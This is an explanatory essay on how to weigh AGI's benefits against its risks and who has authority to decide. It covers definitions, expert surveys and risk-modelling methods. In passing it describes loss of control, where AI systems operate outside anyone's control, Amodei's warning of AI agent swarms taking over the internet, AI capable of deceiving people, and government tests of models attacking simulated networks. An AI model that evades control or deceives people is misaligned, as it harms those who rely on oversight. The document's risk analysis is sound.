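# Weighing the benefits of AGI against its risks, and who should decide

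## What has to be weighed and decided

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing and planning. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of the people involved expect it to speed up medical progress and raise incomes, and many of them also think it could kill a great number of people or end human life. Governing AGI means deciding how much of that danger to accept for how much of that benefit, and who should make that decision.

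### AGI and superintelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. Most definitions since then are similar. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

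Researchers disagree on how to test for AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and skill of one well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10%, and count a system as AGI when it scores 100%. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have made that score out of date, but under the same rule a system that was perfect at the other nine abilities and could not store memories would still score only 90%, however much science it could do. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, also use ten abilities but set no single pass mark. They propose comparing a system, ability by ability, with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Reaching the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would be a much higher standard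 than beating the median adult on all ten. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" could start years earlier or later depending on which test its drafters picked. Both tests measure only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues point out that what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, needs separate study.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary here too. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, requires only that it outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The futurist Jerome Glenn, in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), expects it to be probably more intelligent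 than all of humanity combined. The difference matters because some proposals would forbid superintelligence but leave less capable systems alone.

### What people can control

Governments and companies can influence whether and when anyone builds an AI system, under what safeguards, and who shares the gains, but no law can guarantee that the system will cure cancer or be harmless.

On the first of these, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. On timing, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies called for slower development in September 2026. As for safeguards, Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would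 help novices make biological weapons. Glenn wants a United Nations convention on AGI that would manage the risks and spread the benefits fairly.

These decisions depend on one another. Two years of delay achieve little unless somebody uses them to make the system safer. A strict safeguard may block legitimate research along with dangerous research. How the benefits are shared affects the balance of benefit and risk as well as fairness, because a person who will never be able to afford the new medicines faces the same chance of being killed as a rich patient but gets much less in return.

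### Why the benefits and the dangers are linked

AGI's medical benefits are hard to separate from its dangers because both draw on the same abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines superintelligent systems regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and eliminating every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. A system that could do this would need to predict how molecules act on human cells, design new molecules, and run long programmes of experiments with little supervision. The first two abilities would also help someone design a pathogen or a poison. Research that can be used in both ways is called dual-use. Long, unsupervised planning brings a different danger, which Bengio and colleagues call loss of control. In this scenario, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

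The link also works in favour of safety. AI that finds unknown flaws in software lets defenders repair them. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool for security researchers, foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. But attackers can use the same tool to find targets, so whether more capable AI makes people safer on balance varies by field. In biology, one study they cite suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

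In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), the Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests that a world in which AI can raise growth dramatically may also be one in which the risk to human survival is real. If he is right, it is inconsistent to forecast large benefits but only small dangers. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity also has some reason to doubt that it will abolish ageing.

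Supporters of the October 2025 statement think people can get many of the benefits with less of the risk. They want controllable tools for specific problems in health or energy, and they think most of what the public wants does not require a general system. This is a serious reply, though it addresses loss of control better than misuse. A program that only designs drug molecules has no means of escaping human control, but a criminal could still ask it for a toxin. It is also unclear how much of the hoped-for medical progress such tools could deliver, and people who expect the largest gains usually expect them from general systems.

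### Choosing well and having the right to choose

How much risk is worth taking is a separate question from who may decide that for everyone else, and a correct answer to the first does not settle the second. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he asks any such person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

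Estlund argues that a surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Superior knowledge is not enough, he argues, because other people may reasonably doubt who the experts are. If one religion were true, its followers would know best about many things, but people outside it would still not owe them obedience. He requires a justification for authority to be acceptable to every point of view that is not disqualified by being, for instance, crazy or vicious. He allows these exceptions because requiring everyone's acceptance would give a Nazi a veto.

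Two imaginary cases show the difference between making a good decision about AGI and having the right to make it. In the first, a chief executive correctly calculates that releasing a system will save a vast number of lives at a tiny risk, and releases it without consulting anyone. The release goes well. The choice was good, but the executive had no right to make it for 8 billion people. In the second, an elected legislature holds open hearings and licenses a release within its own borders, relying on a safety study with an error nobody noticed. Thousands of its citizens die. The legislature had the right to make this decision, even though it was a bad one.

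Estlund's model for the second case is the jury. After a properly run trial, a jailer may not free a convict whom he privately thinks innocent, and neighbours may not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them even when it is wrong, partly because trials have some tendency to reach the truth. A coin toss would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody thinks it could justify a prison sentence. Who should decide therefore depends partly on how well they weigh the evidence, and a procedure that does this no better than chance loses its claim to decide. Estlund also says that the duty to accept mistaken decisions has limits, but he doesn't specify them. A mistake that causes extinction is an obvious candidate for exceeding those limits, because no electorate would be left to correct it.

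In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that even if economists know best, it does not follow that they should have more votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory claim to rule than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan's point is strongest where one group can demonstrate that it knows best, which is hard to do about an event that has never happened.

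The statement of 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) would lift its prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, which concerns the weighing, and "strong public buy-in", which concerns the right to proceed. Either condition could be met without the other. In practice, who decides also affects the result. Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does, and that people in poor countries may accept more risk than people in rich ones because an extra thousand dollars matters more to them.

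### The terms used for weighing

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 500, its expected value in lives is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 850. Because expected value is an average, very different gambles can have the same one. The certain death of 80 million people and a 1% chance that all 8 billion die both come to 80 million expected deaths. Many people would not consider them equally bad, because the world could recover from the first.

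Catastrophic and existential risks differ in whether humanity could recover. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, though writers set different thresholds for deaths or dollar losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Berkowitz. That would be a catastrophe, but people would rebuild afterwards. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse could include people surviving but permanently losing control to AI systems. Some writers use the term more loosely. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, applies it to severe damage to human well-being on a global scale. Two people who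 quote a figure for "existential risk" may therefore be estimating different events.

Any benefit or risk also has to be compared with a baseline, which is what would happen without the decision in question. An operation that kills one patient in twenty is reckless for a healthy person but attractive to someone who would otherwise die within months. Bostrom rests much of his argument on this point. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient, while critics of AGI compare it to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by declining to play. If nobody builds superintelligence, he argues, about 170,000 people will still die every day, and dangers from other technologies will remain.

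People can also dispute the baseline. If a rival is about to release a similar system, a company can argue that its own release carries little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the danger that already exists. This reasoning may be sound for each company individually, but if all of them rely on it, the total danger can rise a lot while each company reports a small increase.

Bostrom's surgery comparison suits each person now alive better than it suits humanity as a whole, which has no fatal illness and continues through new births. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million deaths and 132 million births for 2025. Two views differ on whether people not yet born should count in the choice. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on the impersonal view the lives of possible future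 people count as well. If births continued at the 2025 rate for 600 years, about 80 billion more people would live. The expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction today would then be 80 million lives on the person-affecting view and 880 million on the impersonal one, and the second number grows with every further century included. The views also differ about waiting. Someone who dies a year before a cure arrives loses everything the cure had to offer. On the impersonal view that loss still counts, but it is small compared with the benefit to all the later generations who will have the cure if humanity survives. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his analysis and leaves the impersonal one to future work.

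### An invented case with three options

Suppose a developer has built a very capable system in a world of 8 billion people, 62 million of whom die each year from ordinary causes. The developer can release it now, with a 4% chance of killing everyone, release it in two years, after more safety work, with a 2% chance, or never release it. A successful release halves ordinary deaths to 31 million a year from that day on.

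| Option | Chance of killing everyone | Ordinary deaths a year, first two years | Ordinary deaths a year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4% | 31 million, if the release succeeds | 31 million, if the release succeeds |
| Release in two years | 2% | 62 million | 31 million, if the release succeeds |
| Never release | 0% | 62 million | 62 million |

The population and death figures are close to the real ones for 2025, but the rest of the case is simplified. The population stays at 8 billion, no rival has a similar system, any disaster happens on the day of release, and the system affects only how many people die. Everyone also knows the percentages and agrees on them. The case does not specify how many years of benefit to count, whether people not yet born matter, or who makes the choice.

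## What the benefits are and how they can be measured

A benefit is an improvement over the baseline, so measuring one means comparing how things turned out with how they would have turned out otherwise. The invented case above counted only deaths for simplicity. Actual benefits are measured in several units, and an improvement that looks large in one may not show up in another.

### Units of benefit

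Suppose an AI system discovers a drug for a disease that nobody could treat before. Each year 10,000 new patients take it, paying $5,000 each, and each gains three years of life. Each would have paid up to $50,000. The drug adds $50 million a year to output, the market value of what an economy produces. Consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid above the price, is 10,000 × $45,000 = $450 million a year. Each year's patients also gain 30,000 life-years in total, and the discovery counts as one scientific result.

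Then the patent expires and the price falls to $500. The drug now adds only $5 million to output, while consumer surplus rises to $495 million and patients live as long as before. Output therefore leaves out much of the value of things that become cheap or free, as many people expect expert advice to do because of AI. Output also includes spending to repair or prevent damage, so AI-assisted cyberattacks could raise it by making companies buy more security software.

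Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for a product and what they do pay, so it includes the value of free products. Economists often estimate it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a month. With this method, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put Americans' surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion for 2024. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If a drug that adds three years of life sold for $500, a patient who could pay at most $600 would add $100 to the surplus and one who could pay $50,000 would add $49,500, though both would gain the same three years. Surplus also leaves out harm to anyone other than the buyer, and it can count purchases that don't help the buyer, such as a tool that does a student's homework and teaches him nothing.

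Life-years treat the two patients alike. They leave out income and freedom, and they count a year in pain the same as a year in good health unless adjusted for quality. Comparing life-years with money requires a price for a year of life, which the welfare models discussed later provide.

Scientific results are the hardest to count, because a tally of papers counts a cure and a minor correction equally. Counting per scientist can also hide a loss to science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI, and found that the tools increased individual scientists' impact but narrowed the range of topics they collectively studied.

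### Time saved and papers written

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest survey evidence of 2026. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They reported spending a lot of time checking AI output and leaning towards safer questions.

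The scientists made these estimates themselves, with no control group. The estimates also measure hours, which are an input to science rather than a result, and a hypothesis has to be tested before it can lead to a cure.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who did not yet use these agents, and it gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free access to its own agent, Claude Code, for two months. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, and more of them used AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%). They did not submit or post more papers, but six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. Researchers who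 had adopted coding agents on their own did produce more than non-users, but this may be because productive researchers try new tools sooner. The trial avoids that problem by assigning access at random.

### Diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. The agents decide what to ask a patient, order tests, and revise the diagnosis as results come in. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the same work, a separate language model holds the case file and releases a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it.

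EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The size of the benefit depends on whom the system is compared with. Its lead on the hard cases is 61 percentage points over doctors working from memory and 47 over doctors who can look things up. Its advantage, if any, over the specialist teams that normally handle such cases is unknown, because Microsoft compared it only with individual generalists. The simulations also don't show whether anyone would live longer. A correct diagnosis adds life-years only if a treatment exists and the patient's own doctors would have missed the disease or found it too late.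 Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

### Tutoring and productivity

Trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results. Their effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect of the AI tutor, in standard deviations |
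|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | students in 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| US university | 2,379 undergraduates, 30 instructors | −0.37 in final grades |

In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) asked teachers to use an AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons, about 12 hours in all, while other classes carried on as usual (*Teaching with Gemini*). The students then sat a mathematics test without AI. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor available (*One Click Away*). The gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added almost nothing. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and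 in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

The university result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). Giving students an AI tutor lowered their grades relative to other sections of the same course and cut their activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

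Much of the disagreement probably comes from how people used the tutors. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while pupils in Tennessee could choose whether to use the tutors. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes one experiment in which guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use by 0.09, and another in which neither made a clear difference. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), AI Hub for Education counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March, but still warns against applying the findings broadly to American schools.

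National productivity statistics cover the whole economy but cannot isolate the effect of AI, because investment, layoffs and swings in demand also change output per hour, the usual measure. That measure also leaves out the benefit to a patient who gets good free advice from a chatbot at home.

### Why these results say little about AGI

All of these studies tested systems that people use for particular tasks, and a gain on one task produces a smaller gain in the whole project. For example, a research project might need four weeks of reading, coding and analysis and six weeks in the laboratory. AI that does the desk work ten times faster would cut the project from 10 weeks to 6.4, so a team would finish about 1.6 times as many projects. If the desk work took no time at all, the team would still finish only about 1.7 times as many. But if AI did the desk work ten times faster and also ran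 the laboratory three times faster, the project would take 2.4 weeks and the team would finish about 4.2 times as many.

A modest gain today may therefore be close to the limit, or it may grow sharply once AI can do the slow step. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google study, said in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold discovery back. An AGI would by definition be good at nearly all the cognitive tasks, but none of the trials tested whether it could also speed up the physical ones.

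These measures also have limits. A diagnosis test scores only whether diseases are named correctly, and the score stops at 100%, so it could never register a cure. Each trial changed one thing for a few hundred or a few thousand people while the prices, wages and institutions around them stayed the same. AGI would change those too, and it might produce things that nobody has yet thought to price.

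### Benefits lost and benefits postponed

Delaying AGI would only postpone its benefits for some people, but others would never receive them. If AGI would raise a worker's pay by $5,000 a year, a two-year delay costs her $10,000, but she still gets the extra pay in every later year. A mathematical proof is just as true if it arrives two years late. But a patient who dies before a cure arrives never benefits from it, and he also misses the other postponed benefits he would have lived to see if the cure had come in time.

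Some benefits are partly lost if they are delayed. A pupil who leaves school before good AI tutoring arrives can still learn mathematics at 30, but it will be harder to find the time.

In the invented case, a successful release would save 31 million lives a year, so a two-year wait would lose 62 million lives. This count leaves out how much longer the people saved would have lived. If they would have lived one more year on average, the loss is 62 million life-years, and if they would have lived another 20, it is 1.24 billion. The loss would be near the lower figure for a treatment that mostly helps very frail people, and could exceed the higher figure for one that slows ageing.

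Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day is an upper limit on the lives lost to a day's delay, since AGI would not prevent every death. Cures would also come some time after AGI, because companies have to test, make and distribute them. This lag changes whom a delay harms but does not make the loss any less real. If the lag is five years, a two-year delay in AGI harms the people who die in the sixth and seventh years after AGI would otherwise have arrived, rather than those who die during the delay itself.

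The baseline matters here as well. If less capable AI would find some of the same cures during the wait, delay destroys less.

### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can get most of AGI's benefits without building it. He uses the term to mean autonomous general intelligence and thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, which could then replace people entirely and act outside their control. Many useful systems lack at least one of these properties. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but does little else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A chat assistant can discuss almost anything, but it waits for instructions. Aguirre calls these systems Tool AI and wants governments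 to allow them. He also wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use and to hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous combinations.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports him. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants. If laboratory work is the slow step, a more general AI that speeds up desk work adds little, as in the example where making desk work instant raised a team's output only from 1.6 times to 1.7 times. Supervised systems can also do original work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses and human experts choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

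Critics reply that speeding up science depends on general ability. A research project involves many different tasks, and a specialised model does one of them. As long as people have to frame the question, connect the steps and notice when a result makes no sense, their working hours limit the pace. Codreanu and colleagues found that general language models and specialised models complement each other, with the general ones handling analysis, coding and writing and the specialised ones making predictions within a field. Without the general models, the specialised ones would be less useful.

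Microsoft's diagnosis system is also in large part a by-product of work on general AI. Its panel of agents runs on general-purpose language models from other companies. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that the panel raised these models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. But much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

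This is good evidence against relying on specialised models alone, but much weaker evidence against Aguirre's proposal, because a general model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor is not highly autonomous. The remaining dispute is over how much more people would gain by letting a general system run whole research programmes without human direction.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) studies 207,000 research sessions and models how AI could speed up discovery. In statistics and computer science, current AI abilities could roughly double research output, and automating every step that involves no physical work could multiply it by 15 or 16. These figures are scenarios that follow from the paper's assumptions, not forecasts. If the larger figure is right, limiting AI to the role of an assistant would give up most of the possible gain in those two fields.

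In biology and chemistry, by contrast, laboratory work limits progress, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes in its account of the study. Most of the life-years at stake depend on those fields. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can still help by comparing past experiments with new hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, so that researchers learn more from each new experiment. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much laboratory time it would save. For now, Aguirre's claim looks stronger for medicine than for software, unless AGI would also build robots to do the laboratory work.

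Funders could help settle this dispute by giving matched research teams the same disease, budget and laboratory hours. Half the teams would use specialised models and closely supervised assistants, and the other half would let autonomous agents plan and run the whole programme. After several years, outside laboratories would count how many findings from each group they could reproduce. If the supervised teams produced nearly as many, Aguirre would be right about that field. If the autonomous teams' lead grew with each generation of models, his critics would have a strong argument that AGI would widen it further. The experiment would be slow, and it could not include AGI without first building it.

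### Forecasts from people with a stake

The largest forecasts of benefit come from people who are building AI. Dario Amodei predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. His company, Anthropic, needs investors, and such a forecast helps attract them. People who own shares in AI companies also gain when others believe it. The forecasters may be sincere, but people who expect enormous benefits are more likely to found or invest in an AI company, so even sincere developers would be more optimistic than experts in general.

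The same selection affects surveys of users. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and scientists who found the tool useless had little reason to sign up. All three researchers also work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

No fixed percentage corrects for a company's interest in its own results, but some company results deserve more trust than others. Anthropic published the finding that its coding agent had not led to more papers, although it had reason to hope for the opposite. A company's randomised trial with an outcome fixed in advance is stronger evidence than an essay by its chief executive. It also helps to separate the effects AI would have at a given level of ability from the chance of reaching that level. Someone who gives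 the 16-fold scenario a 20% chance, and otherwise expects output to double, should expect a multiplier of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.8, less than a third of the 16-fold increase.

Most independent estimates concern AI as it is now, including the education trials in Tennessee and at the US university and the $97 billion of consumer surplus. The best-known independent forecast for the whole economy is much lower than the developers'. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. US output per person normally grows by about that much in four months. Acemoglu based his figure on how many existing tasks AI could do more cheaply. He thought AI was unlikely to greatly advance the process of science within the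 decade, so he left out that effect, on which Amodei's forecast depends almost entirely.

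## How the risks are estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

Trials can measure what people gain from current AI, even if the results are weak evidence about AGI. The worst harm AGI could do has never happened, so every published estimate of its probability is indirect. Researchers survey experts, run forecasting tournaments, test what AI systems can do, or model the steps that would lead to a disaster.

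### Why past frequencies are not enough

Nobody has built AGI before, so there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate its risks. Car insurers have one. They use the accident records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class, to estimate how likely a driver is to crash. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but for cars this matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the estimate might shift by about 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for setting a premium.

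Aircraft and nuclear reactors seldom fail, so engineers assess their risks partly by listing the ways each part can fail, estimating how often each failure happens, and working out which combinations would cause an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on reactors, in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method works when engineers can specify the possible failures in advance. Engineers can do that for a cooling pump but not for a general-purpose AI system, which people use in ways its developers never considered and whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

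Scientists can estimate the risk from an event nobody has witnessed if they know how small events relate to large ones. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of enormous ones. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No such relationship connects today's AI accidents to extinction. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

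### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, covering 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

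Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

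These are estimates of catastrophe, which in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An expert could therefore give cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe while thinking extinction impossible. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

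The 18 figures are also hard to combine. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same event would trigger all of them, that chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they think the risks are probably correlated.

The experts were specialists in AI risk and had no established record as forecasters. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, all of whom had chosen it as one of their fields. The experts had to imagine for themselves what "pragmatic" measures would involve, so the fall from 21% to 12% does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

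### Estimates of extinction

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters directly about extinction. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few in either group changed their minds. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

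The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause either human extinction or the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists, 2025 | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
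| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | no limit | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Much of the gap between the first row and the others comes from defining the event differently. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments whose definition required 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But the two groups in the 2022 tournament answered the same question, so definitions cannot explain why their medians differ by a factor of eight. All the extinction figures predate the AI systems of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.

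### How errors multiply along a chain

Another method breaks a disaster into steps and estimates how likely each one is. The table shows this for an invented case, an AI-assisted attack on a power company within the next year. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Half the best guess | Best guess | Double the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group obtains a capable model without safeguards | 20% | 40% | 80% |
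| The group tries to break into the power company | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The break-in succeeds | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| The blackout kills more than 1,000 people | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All four steps | 0.015% | 0.24% | 3.84% |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 256, even though each guess is off by at most a factor of two. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but if each guess is equally likely to be half or double the true value, independently of the others, the result will be wrong by a factor of four or more in 10 cases out of 16.

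The average of those 16 cases is 0.59%, more than twice the best guess, because the large overshoots outweigh the undershoots. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages are misleading when the steps are this uncertain. His chain gives a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Commenters on the paper disputed which kind of average forecasters should use. The ordinary average is correct for calculating expected value. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 10% should act as if it were 5%, even though 5% is certainly not the true figure.

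The steps can also depend on a common cause. With stronger models, more groups would attack and more of their attacks would succeed. Suppose the models criminals can get are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, 35% of groups attack and 55% of attacks succeed. If they are weak, both figures are 5%. The averages are still 20% and 30%, as in the table, but the chance of all four steps rises from 0.24% to 0.39%.

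A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents such links. Each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In the invented case, the strength of the models would be a node with arrows to both the attempt and the break-in. If tests established that the models were strong, the analyst would update that node and the chance of disaster would rise to 0.77%.

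Jackson and colleagues think such networks are promising because they can combine tests, past incidents and expert judgement. But each node needs a table with a row for every combination of its causes. Three yes-or-no causes require 8 rows and ten require 1,024, often with hardly any data to fill them. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving after each attack. Most current risk models avoid these difficulties by assuming that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Networks also leave out any route to disaster that their builders didn't think of.

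### What a capability test establishes

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulation yet, Zero Energy. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

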